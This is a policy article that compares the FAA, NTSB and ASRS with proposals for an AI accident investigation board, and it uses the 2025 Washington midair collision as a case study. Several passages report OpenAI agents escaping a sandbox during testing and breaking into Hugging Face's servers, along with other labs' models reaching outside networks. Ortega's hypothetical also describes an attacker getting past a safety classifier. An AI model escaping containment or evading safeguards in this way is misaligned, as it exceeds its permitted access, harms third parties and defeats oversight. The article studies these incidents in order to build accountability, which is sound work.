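# Aviation safety as a model for AI risk: accident investigation, incident reporting and certification

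## The aviation safety system and how it entered AI policy

The aviation model of AI governance is a loose family of proposals to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) through institutions like those of civil aviation. Advocates usually have the United States system in mind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and approves aircraft designs before they enter service. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA for the FAA, collects confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it makes no rules. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a counterpart to the NTSB for algorithms in 2016. Ten years later, after AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, two members of Congress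 introduced a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board.

### What each body may do

Before aircraft of a new design can enter service, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design. If a dangerous fault turns up in aircraft already in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct it. The FAA also decides what equipment aircraft must carry in crowded airspace.

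Reports of accidents and incidents reveal hazards that certification missed. Aviation specialists distinguish an accident, in which people die or the aircraft suffers substantial damage, from an incident, in which the risk of an accident rises substantially. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. A near miss is an incident that almost became an accident. Operators must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents. Sometimes only the people in the cockpit know about a near miss. The ASRS relies on voluntary reports and offers confidentiality to encourage them.

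The NTSB begins its work after an accident. It determines the probable cause, a formal finding on why the accident happened, to prevent similar accidents rather than to assign legal fault. It then sends safety recommendations to the regulators, companies, legislatures or others who could act on them, though recipients may decline to do so.

| | FAA | ASRS | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before a design enters service, and again if a fault appears later | After an event that a reporter thinks unsafe, usually one without harm | After an accident or serious incident |
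| What it produces | Certificates, rules, airworthiness directives | Anonymised reports and alerts | A probable cause and safety recommendations |
| What it can compel | Changes to designs and operations | Nothing | Evidence, but no change in anyone's conduct |
| The AI slogan | "FAA for AI" | "ASRS for AI" | "NTSB for AI" |

### From finding to design change

Together the three bodies form a loop. An investigation or an accumulation of reports leads to a finding and then a recommendation. If a regulator or legislature turns the recommendation into a rule, manufacturers change their designs to comply, and the next aircraft to come up for approval has to meet the new standard.

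A recent case shows both the loop and where it tends to stall. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines flight and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that the helicopter crew had not switched on ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. The airliner had no ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and shows pilots where other aircraft are. FAA rules require ADS-B Out in crowded airspace but do not require ADS-B In. Using a simulation, NTSB investigators found that ADS-B In would have alerted the airline crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

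Besides the missing equipment, the investigators found that there had been warnings for years. According to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026), they counted thousands of earlier occasions when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come unsafely close near the airport. After a near miss at the same spot in 2013, a working group recommended that the FAA remove or relocate the helicopter route, and the FAA chose not to. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that whole organisations had failed to "act on readily available data". Data was plentiful, but the regulator failed to turn the recommendation into a rule.

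The NTSB made 50 recommendations, and much of the response came from Congress. The House and the Senate passed competing bills. The NTSB published a side-by-side comparison of the House bill with its own recommendations and told lawmakers that the bill fell short. On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the transportation committees announced a compromise in principle that would require aircraft carrying ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well. AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reports that the rules for military aircraft remained unsettled, and that the main pilots' union wants receivers built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts, instead of portable devices. Building them in would complete the path from accident investigation to design change. By then the NTSB had been recommending locator systems of this kind for decades, as The Straits Times notes, and the head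 of the pilots' union said Congress had to act because the FAA had not.

Even so, the overall record draws people to the model. According to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, last updated in August 2024, the board has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967. It has also issued more than 15,500 safety recommendations, across all modes of transport, to more than 2,470 recipients. Recipients carried out the recommended action in 82 percent of the roughly 12,700 recommendations that the board has closed, a high rate for a body that cannot order anyone to act. The figure is somewhat generous, because roughly 2,800 recommendations were still open, and one that its recipient ignores for years does not lower the rate until the board closes it.

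These counts of work done and recommendations adopted do not measure how safe flying is. To show that, advocates often cite a figure like McGregor's, an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He took it from a personal blog on aviation, so it deserves some caution, though few people would dispute that the rate has fallen. The Washington collision was the deadliest crash on US soil since 2001. It is harder to say how much of the improvement the loop explains. McGregor credits much of it to systematic analysis of past accidents, but he also mentions decades of better safety systems and training, some of which engineers would presumably have developed anyway.

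### Why the investigator left the regulator

The present system took about fifty years to develop, and public shock after particular crashes drove much of the change. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for investigating aircraft accidents as well as regulating flying. In 1931 a crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous college football coach. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology, the public grief that followed forced the department to release all its accident reports for the first time. A 1935 crash killed a US senator, Bronson Cutting, and the dispute over that investigation eventually led to an independent Air Safety Board. Accident investigation lost that independence in 1940, when the work passed to a bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated the airlines. In 1956 two airliners collided over the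 Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and Congress responded with the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA.

In 1967 Congress gathered the federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation and set up the NTSB inside it as a nominally independent board. State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives* records that the board began on 1 April 1967 with 185 staff, all from the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau. Its position was awkward because it investigated the FAA, which had moved into the same department, and depended on that department for its administration.

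The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 ended this arrangement, and the NTSB left the Department of Transportation on 1 April 1975. Lawmakers reasoned that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The NTSB explains that the department runs and regulates much of the transport system, and that an accident may expose a deficiency in that system. An investigator inside the department would then have to criticize its own superiors. The Washington collision is the sort of case the lawmakers had in mind, since a central question was why the FAA had not moved a helicopter route.

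As a separate investigator, the NTSB has no authority to write rules. If it did, it would be judging its own rules after the next crash, and its findings would be less credible. Anyone who proposes a similar body for AI has to decide whether to withhold rulemaking authority from it too, and has to find a regulator to receive its recommendations.

### The AI terms

People use general-purpose AI models for many kinds of task, including some that the developer did not list in advance. The same model may summarise a contract for one customer and write software for another. McGregor identified this difficulty early, noting that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined operating context, whereas people can apply intelligent systems in any context.

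Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable of these models. Lawmakers have tended to draw the boundary by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, no longer in force, required reports to the government above 10<sup>26</sup>. Ansari thinks training computation is an incomplete guide to capability, because a model trained with a hundredth of the computation may match a larger one if it makes repeated attempts at each problem or reasons for longer.

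An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, until it finishes a task. Developers build one by placing a model in a loop with tools and a lasting memory. Much of what the agent can do comes from that surrounding software, as Ansari stresses, and it can make a modest model powerful. Anyone hoping to certify AI as the FAA certifies aircraft would first have to decide what counts as the "design", since the model may stay the same while the agent around it changes.

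A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where developers test a system so that it cannot affect the outside world. It serves roughly the same purpose as a closed test range, but a sandbox that developers believe is isolated may turn out not to be.

### How the analogy travelled

People in computer security proposed copying aviation's system of accident investigation long before people in AI did. The first call for a "Cyber NTSB" dates from 1991, but the US government did not set one up until February 2022, when it created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed major cyber incidents.

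Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, was the early advocate of this model for algorithms. He made the case in an opinion article in November 2016 and again in a London lecture in May 2017. The lecture slides, Shneiderman (2017), *Algorithmic Accountability*, name three kinds of oversight: planning oversight, such as zoning boards and environmental impact statements; continuous monitoring, such as the Federal Reserve's; and retrospective analysis, illustrated by a message the NTSB posted in July 2013. He also noted that any such board would have to settle how independent it is, including whether it has subpoena power, and whether it can enforce its recommendations. According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated*, his proposed National Algorithms Safety Board would go beyond retrospective analysis of failures to review programs and disclose how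 they work. Comparing such a board to the NTSB could give readers the mistaken impression that the NTSB inspects aircraft before they fly.

In November 2020 McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures that he modelled on aviation's accident records. It opened with more than 1,000 reports, mostly from the press and academic writing. These are weaker evidence than the NTSB's aviation records, which are based on the agency's own investigations.

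Shneiderman returned to his proposal in March 2023 with a more open question. Maryland Today's *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* summarises an essay in which he asked whether existing bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Securities and Exchange Commission could do the work instead, and whether accounting firms and insurers might help. Two months later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models and have the power to withdraw a licence, a role much closer to the FAA's than the NTSB's.

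Licensing received far more attention than a review board in the spring of 2023. That June, in the OODA Loop trade article *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?*, Daniel Pereira expressed surprise that the review-board model had "not gained much traction". Senator Chuck Schumer had just announced a framework for AI legislation with five pillars, none of which was an investigating body. Pereira proposed letting the AI Incident Database grow into a self-governing review board. This had the advantage of speed, since a private catalogue could expand while Congress deliberated. But an investigator needs evidence such as company logs, and a catalogue of published reports cannot require a company to hand them over.

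An event that looked more like an accident revived the review board. In July 2026 the public learned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had reached outside networks during internal tests. Two nonprofit research groups examined the OpenAI case, but unlike NTSB investigators, they had access to limited records for six days, on OpenAI's terms.

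On 18 November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) tied its timing to a series of technology outages, so the agent breaches were probably only part of the motive. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the new board, like the NTSB, would look for root causes and recommend remedies. It could not write rules or penalise companies, and its reviews would not decide who was legally at fault. The board would sit within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and a companion bill would formally make that department the lead federal agency for risk in the information technology sector. The NTSB was also housed within a federal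 department in 1967, before Congress moved it out.

"NTSB for AI", "FAA for AI" and "ASRS for AI" are therefore three different proposals, although people who invoke aviation often conflate them. An NTSB for AI needs access to evidence after something has gone wrong, and independence from whoever might be at fault. An FAA for AI needs the legal power to keep a model off the market and a test good enough to justify using that power. An ASRS for AI mainly needs to let engineers report near misses without losing their jobs. A government could adopt any one of these without the others, and someone who opposes licensing may still want an investigator. The ROOT CAUSE Act, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, would create an investigator without changing the approval of models or the confidential reporting of near misses.

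## How the NTSB investigates an accident

On 29 January 2025, a Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided near Reagan National Airport with a jet that PSA Airlines was operating for American Airlines. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac, and 67 people died, 64 of them on the jet. The accident went through every stage of a major NTSB investigation. The board adopted its findings on 27 January 2026 and traced the collision to decisions by the FAA.

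### Notification and launch

Federal regulations require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and to preserve the wreckage, recorders and records until investigators take custody of them. These duties apply before anyone knows what went wrong, so an airline cannot wait to see whether the accident reflects badly on it.

According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year, across all modes of transport, and assists with about 450 abroad. Most cases are small, but for a major accident the agency sends a "go team" under an investigator-in-charge. Each NTSB specialist on the team leads a working group on one subject. The survival factors group, for example, documents impact forces, injuries, the evacuation and the rescue. A board member travels with the team as its spokesperson,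 and another specialist assists victims' families.

The team sets up a command post near the scene, usually in a hotel. At the first meeting, it decides which outside organisations will take part and which groups they will join. The groups then meet every evening to compare progress, and NTSB (2024) guidance bars journalists, lawyers and the outside organisations' press officers from these meetings. The NTSB's 2002 *Aviation Investigation Manual* plans for more than 100 technical specialists on an inquiry of this size.

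While the groups work, the NTSB controls the wreckage and decides when to release it. Crews pulled the Black Hawk from the river on 6 February. Engineers at the agency's laboratory read the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, as they do for most serious crashes. The laboratory finished work on 529 recording devices in 2025, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

The wreckage could not show whether the collision was an isolated event, so NTSB researchers searched safety reports and position data from aircraft and radar for earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport. They found thousands, which is the main reason investigators shifted their focus from the two crews to the design of the airspace. The near-miss reports became evidence in the investigation, although nobody had acted on them in time to prevent the collision.

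The board can issue recommendations before it finishes an investigation. On 7 March 2025, 37 days after the collision, it sent the FAA two urgent recommendations because the helicopter route passed too close to aircraft using runway 33. The board labels a recommendation "urgent" only when delay could soon cost lives in a similar accident. According to the NTSB, the Secretary of Transportation acted on both recommendations immediately.

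### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 staff, too few to include an expert on every airframe, engine and cockpit instrument in service, so it borrows experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. The law makes the FAA a party to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB alone chooses the others. They usually include the airline and the unions of the pilots and flight attendants. Only organisations that can supply technical knowledge may be parties, and their staff report to the NTSB during the inquiry. Nobody in a legal or litigation role may represent a party.

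Parties help to establish the facts but, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, take no part in the later analysis or report writing. Each working group's chair writes a factual report, and the parties in the group check it for accuracy. Parties may also submit their own proposed findings and recommendations. The NTSB publishes these, so if a manufacturer argues that the pilots were at fault, the pilots' union can read the argument and answer it.

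The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the people who know most about a product tend to work for the company that may owe damages for it. The best-known failure came after TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators concentrated on vapour in the centre fuel tank. Boeing had studied heating in the same tank in 1980, on a military version of the aircraft, but the NTSB did not receive the study until 1999. Whether Boeing concealed the study or lost track of it, the investigators did not know it existed and so could not request it.

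The NTSB had by then commissioned a review from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) concluded that the parties' interest in the outcome could compromise an investigation, and that the risk grew with the complexity of the accident and the money at stake. RAND advised the board to keep the system and draw on more independent experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories. The advice was sensible, but an outside expert might not have known about the 1980 study either.

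Party status does not seem to lead to lenient findings. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 flown by Alaska Airlines, and the NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The board identified the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight in its factory, and it listed weak FAA oversight as a contributing factor. The FAA was also a party to the investigation of the Washington collision, where the findings against it were harsher. These cases suggest that excluding the parties from the analysis works reasonably well. The process is weaker earlier, when investigators depend on a company to tell them what evidence exists.

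### Subpoenas, hearings and the public docket

If a company or witness will not cooperate, the board can issue a subpoena for testimony or documents and ask a federal court to enforce it. For breaches of several of the investigation rules, the U.S. Code's *Enforcement and Penalties* section sets a civil penalty of at most $1,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation. That is a trivial sum for an aircraft manufacturer, so most of the pressure probably comes from the court order and the publicity a refusal would bring. The penalty does not apply to service members on duty, whom the military disciplines itself. In the Washington collision, which involved an Army crew and aircraft, the NTSB therefore had less direct leverage over the Army side than over the other.

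The board may also hold a public investigative hearing, where witnesses testify under oath. Only board members, NTSB staff and the parties may ask questions. The hearing on the Washington collision ran for 33 hours over three days in the summer of 2025.

The NTSB puts its factual reports in a public docket, along with the transcripts of any hearing. The docket for the collision came to more than 19,000 pages. Anyone who doubts the board's conclusion can check the evidence, as can airlines that fly similar routes. Investigators withhold some material, and the law limits what litigants can obtain from cockpit recordings, partly so that pilots will speak freely in the cockpit.

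### The analysis and the vote

NTSB staff piece together the sequence of events and draft a report with a proposed probable cause. In a routine case, the director of the relevant office approves it. The alternative, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, is a public meeting where the board members debate the draft and vote. Only 18 of the 1,436 reports the agency completed in 2025 went to the board.

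The NTSB counted 74 findings in the collision report, but Homendy (2026) later gave the number as 75 in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*. According to Shepardson's summary of the probable cause in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguard to separate them from airliners. It had also failed to review its own data or act on advice to move the helicopters away.

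The cause the board names affects what it recommends. If it had named only the two crews' failure to avoid each other, its recommendations would have dealt mainly with pilot training and lookout, and the route would have stayed where it was. Because the board treated the airspace as having made that failure likely, it could address its recommendations to the organisations that designed and supervised the airspace.

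The independence of the vote depends on the five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. Members whose terms have ended may stay and vote until a successor arrives, but the president can replace them whenever the Senate confirms someone else. According to the budget request, the board had four members in April 2026, and the terms of two had already expired, one of them at the end of 2023. This is a weakness in an agency whose findings often embarrass the sitting administration, though it is not evidence that anyone pressured the board over the collision.

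### Investigation without blame

The international standard for accident investigation is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." ICAO's members apply the standard in their own investigations and when they help with one another's. The NTSB works on the same principle and describes its investigations as fact-finding.

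To reassure companies that face lawsuits after an accident, Congress restricted the use of NTSB reports in court. Title 49, section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions, so a plaintiff's lawyer cannot read the board's finding of probable cause to a jury. NTSB regulations apply this rule only to the report containing the board's own conclusions. Lawyers can use the factual reports, and investigators may testify about what they observed, but not about the cause.

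This compromise preserves victims' access to the evidence and gives companies and the board less reason to fight over how a court might read each sentence of a report. The rule applies only to suits for damages, so it doesn't restrict prosecutors or the FAA. It also doesn't protect manufacturers from bad publicity when the board names them, and Boeing received a lot of it after the Alaska Airlines accident.

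The board's lack of regulatory power also makes cooperation easier, because an engineer who admits a mistake to an NTSB investigator is not speaking to the agency that issues fines. The NTSB's one role in enforcement is to hear appeals. Pilots, mechanics and others can ask its judges to overturn FAA action against their certificates, and the judges received 284 such cases in 2025.

### What happens to a recommendation

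The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must by law reply in writing to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. NTSB staff assess each reply and propose a classification, which the board members approve. A recommendation can stay open, sometimes for many years, with the response classified as unacceptable. Eventually the board closes it and records whether the recipient carried it out, found an acceptable alternative or failed to act.

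The official adoption rate remains 82 percent, now of more than 13,000 closed recommendations. The 2025 annual report breaks down the latest year:

| Recommendations in 2025 | All recipients | FAA only |
|---|---|---|
| Closed after acceptable action | 113 | 9 |
| Closed after unacceptable action | 12 | 6 |
| Open with an unacceptable response at year's end | not given | 60 |

The FAA accounted for half of the failures. Fifteen closed recommendations in one year are too few to establish a trend, but the 60 unsatisfactory replies still on file fit the same pattern. This may be partly because a federal rule is harder to produce than a change to a company's manual. The FAA has to justify the cost and consult the industry, whereas an operator can often act before the investigation ends. The NTSB counted 356 safety improvements in 2025 that followed from its work without a formal recommendation,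 320 of them in aviation.

### Fifty recommendations in Congress

The most important recommendation from the collision concerned ADS-B In, the cockpit display of nearby aircraft. The NTSB had urged its adoption since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Homendy says the technology would have prevented the collision. In the board's simulation, it gave the helicopter crew 48 seconds of warning, in addition to the airline crew's 59, according to Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères*. Either crew would probably have had time to turn, but a simulation cannot show what the pilots would have done, so it supports a slightly weaker claim than Homendy's.

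In December 2025, before the board had finished its investigation, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require operators to install ADS-B equipment by the end of 2031. In February 2026 House leaders brought the bill to a vote under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It fell one vote short, 264 to 133, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

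Part of the dispute was about secrecy. ADS-B Out uses mostly unencrypted channels, so flight-tracking apps can pick up a military aircraft's position. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had an exemption for certain military aircraft. The Senate bill would have confined exemptions to "sensitive government missions", while the House bill, the ALERT Act, left more to the FAA and gave the military more leeway. In a letter to the House committees, Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) declined to support the ALERT Act as introduced. The House passed its bill in April by 396 to 10.

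On 27 July the two bills were still unreconciled, and Homendy complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps. FAA head Bryan Bedford had told Reuters that month that his agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. According to Roll Call, an Army investigation published in October strengthened the Senate's case. The Army found that the Black Hawk had not transmitted its position partly because of an equipment failure, though the crew also had permission to fly without transmitting. It recommended that Army aircraft use ADS-B Out around the busiest airports and carry receivers over dense cities.

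November's compromise left the military provisions open. They were still unsettled in early December 2026, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, lawmakers will have to start again.

Late in November, 47 of the 50 recommendations remained open, as Infobae's *El Ejército quiere retomar los entrenamientos de helicóptero sobre el aeropuerto Reagan* (2026) reports. The figure understates what has changed, because the board keeps a recommendation open until the work is complete. For instance, controllers around the airport are no longer allowed to rely only on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. But the Army was planning to resume training flights there as early as 1 December, and the NTSB had not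 seen its operating plan. The board could not have stopped the flights, though the FAA could have, because they need its approval. After objections from lawmakers and the NTSB, the Army postponed them and is now aiming for January.

### Fewer investigators

The NTSB's funding rose from $129.3 million in 2023 to $145 million in 2025, but its staff fell from a peak of 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 416 on 30 September 2025, after retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. The agency expected more people to leave in 2026 and has asked for enough money to return to 445 employees. It also wants $42 million to move its headquarters, and warned Congress that without that money it would have to cut safety staff.

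The agency still completed 18 percent more reports in 2025 than in 2024, so the loss of staff had not yet shown up in that total. The strain may appear elsewhere, because a smaller staff depends more on the parties to an investigation, as RAND warned about 25 years earlier, when the board was also short-staffed. Major investigations already take a year or more, far longer than the time between AI model releases.

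### What an imitator would have to reproduce

Accident investigations depend on what was recorded. In October 2024 a Boston streetcar passed a double red signal and derailed. The transit authority had not fitted cameras to all its streetcars, and the NTSB could not determine why the operator had failed to stop. Regulators require airliners to carry recorders, and the law protects the recorders after a crash. An AI investigator would have whatever logs the developer had chosen to keep, unless another body had already specified the logs, required the developer to preserve them, and defined which events trigger a report.

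The party system may be the hardest part of the NTSB's process to copy for AI. In aviation, the airline, the manufacturer and the unions often have opposing interests and enough expertise to catch one another's errors. After a failure in a frontier model, the developer might be the only organisation that understands the system well, leaving no other party able to contradict it. An AI board would need more technical staff of its own, or more outside researchers with real access, than the NTSB has ever had.

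A new agency would need legislation to get subpoena power and to keep its reports out of court. Congress would have to decide whether the court protection should cover AI companies, whose liability is far less settled than that of airlines. The agency would also need members whom the government could not easily replace, and a regulator required at least to respond to its recommendations. The FAA's record shows that a requirement to respond can achieve little on its own.

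NTSB investigators handle more than a thousand accidents a year, most of them obscure, and the people who lead major investigations first train on routine ones. An AI board with two or three serious cases a year would have trouble building up that experience and might also struggle to keep its engineers.

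## Expert proposals for an AI accident investigation board

Experts who have proposed an AI accident investigator disagree about how closely it should resemble the NTSB. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal body that closely resembles it. Alejandro Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would let the investigating agency order companies to change their practices, which the NTSB cannot do. Michelle Sipics, a fellow of the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, wrote a cooperative framework for a single office in Utah. Others have proposed an investigator as part of a broader plan. For example, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls for one but is mainly about mandatory reporting.

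### A federal investigator with subpoena power

Arnold and Llerena published their proposal in The Guardian on 8 September 2026, less than two months after the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. Common Dreams' *‘Urgency Is Real’* quotes much of it. Their main complaint was that the government could not find out what had happened. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general had shown interest, but no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". According to CBS News, the outside researchers did not evaluate a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own network because it fell outside the period covered by the data OpenAI had shared.

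The federal body that Arnold and Llerena propose could compel documents and testimony. It would have the staff and money to examine the AI systems involved, and could bring in outside groups such as METR, one of the two nonprofits that reviewed the breach. They cite the NTSB as their model, including aircraft operators' duty to preserve wreckage and records. They would also give developers some protection. The body could investigate only after a clear trigger and would have to keep to that incident. The law would shield certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority, to keep several from investigating the same event.

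The main difference between this design and the review OpenAI allowed is that the board could compel cooperation. Under the NTSB's statute, as published by GovInfo, a court may order someone to comply with a board subpoena and punish disobedience as contempt. An AI company that refused to cooperate with a similar board would face court action as well as bad publicity.

A subpoena can only produce records that exist. To reconstruct what an agent did, investigators would need its instructions, its actions and any changes to its permissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisation's records of its safeguards, its assumptions about risk, and who approved what. The paper warns that the memory systems developers now build for agents may not support this kind of reconstruction. A business that runs a product on another company's model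 may also be unable to monitor everything its users enter, and logging all of it would raise privacy concerns. A duty to preserve evidence after an incident would therefore not be enough without rules on what developers must record beforehand.

Arnold and Llerena also think the existing legal requirements for reporting incidents are insufficient. The investigator they propose could not open a case on an incident it had not heard about. They have had some access to lawmakers. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote at a discussion of agents escaping containment that their institute co-hosted, according to LawAI.

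### An incident regime with binding orders

Ortega wrote *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) more than a year before the breach, and it covers only the most extreme threats, such as attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. He begins with how a company can tell that something reportable has happened, a problem that Arnold and Llerena leave to Congress.

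He would have the developer settle most of this before release in a national security case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a frontier model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. For instance, a developer might claim that the model cannot help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and support the claim with a trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

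An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then find someone using the model for guidance in attacking an electricity substation. The developer would have an incident to report even if the attack failed, so the definition includes near misses.

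Ortega thinks this is easier to apply than the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of a serious hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on duty at an AI company may not know whether an attack on a water treatment plant could plausibly turn into a disaster, but they can more easily check whether it contradicts something the company has already written.

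The weakness is that a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims would close the loophole but bring back some of the vagueness he wanted to avoid, because much ordinary misuse might weaken them slightly. He does not say how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened.

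The developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Other dangerous industries have similar deadlines. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to notify their regulator, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. Once the developer had reported an incident, the agency would coordinate any emergency response and, after the danger had passed, could look for the root cause.

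Ortega illustrates the process with an invented case. An attacker uses a model to write targeted phishing emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer discovers this and notifies the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the operator and passes the attacker's details to the police. About three weeks later, the agency obtains the full log of the attacker's exchanges with the model. It finds that he used a new trick to get past the classifier, a smaller model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Its staff vary his inputs to see which parts mattered, then use access to the model's internal workings to generate other inputs that would also have got past the classifier. Ortega does not expect that access to explain why the model answered as it did, since researchers do not yet have reliable tools for this.

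At the end of the case, the agency orders every developer whose national security case ignored phishing to amend it, and requires developers to run the agency's new tests before releasing a model. In aviation, the NTSB could only have recommended these steps, and the FAA would have decided whether to require them. Ortega justifies combining the two roles by pointing to other industries, especially nuclear power, where one agency investigates accidents and writes the safety rules.

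Ortega's regime covers only models that companies have released to the public. The July breach happened during internal testing and, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026), involved an unreleased prototype as well as a named OpenAI model, so his rules would probably not have required a report. He mentions that companies could write national security cases for models they use internally. Such cases looked like an optional extra in 2025, but any new version of the proposal would probably have to start with them.

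### A voluntary framework for Utah

Sipics's guide appeared in March 2026. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, she wrote it for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "regulatory sandbox". Companies in the sandbox try out products under state supervision and are temporarily exempt from some state rules. One participant, Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions, and KSL's *The trust factor* describes its programme as the first state-approved one to let AI take part in medical decisions. If the system renewed a prescription that a doctor would have stopped, the office would need to find out why, and Sipics argues that it lacks a clear process for doing so.

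Sipics proposes that state officials, developers and industry experts jointly investigate cases where a generative AI system causes direct harm. Drawing on safety practice in aviation and health care, she wants the teams to focus on finding root causes and preventing a repeat instead of on penalties. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings. She hopes this will earn them public trust and that other companies will copy them. She thinks a consistent national system is still "a ways off".

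The framework could start quickly because each company already operates under its own agreement with Utah. The office could presumably add a duty to cooperate to these agreements without waiting for legislation. However, a frontier developer that doesn't need regulatory relief from Utah has no reason to sign the pledge.

The office would also be investigating its own decisions, because it would have let the product onto the market on special terms. It belongs to the state Department of Commerce, and its job includes working directly with companies that build AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation because of a milder conflict of interest. Publishing the findings would help, but the company and the office might both prefer a gentle account, and nobody else on the team would have a clear interest in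 challenging it.

### The designs side by side

| | NTSB | Arnold and Llerena | Ortega | Utah framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every civil aviation accident, and significant events elsewhere in transport | A serious AI incident that meets a clear trigger | An event that weakens a claim in a national security case | Direct harm from a generative AI system |
| Records and model access | Subpoenas that courts enforce, and a duty to preserve evidence | Power to compel documents and testimony, and to examine the systems | Logs and documents, extensive use of the model, some access to its internal workings | Whatever the company's agreement with the state provides |
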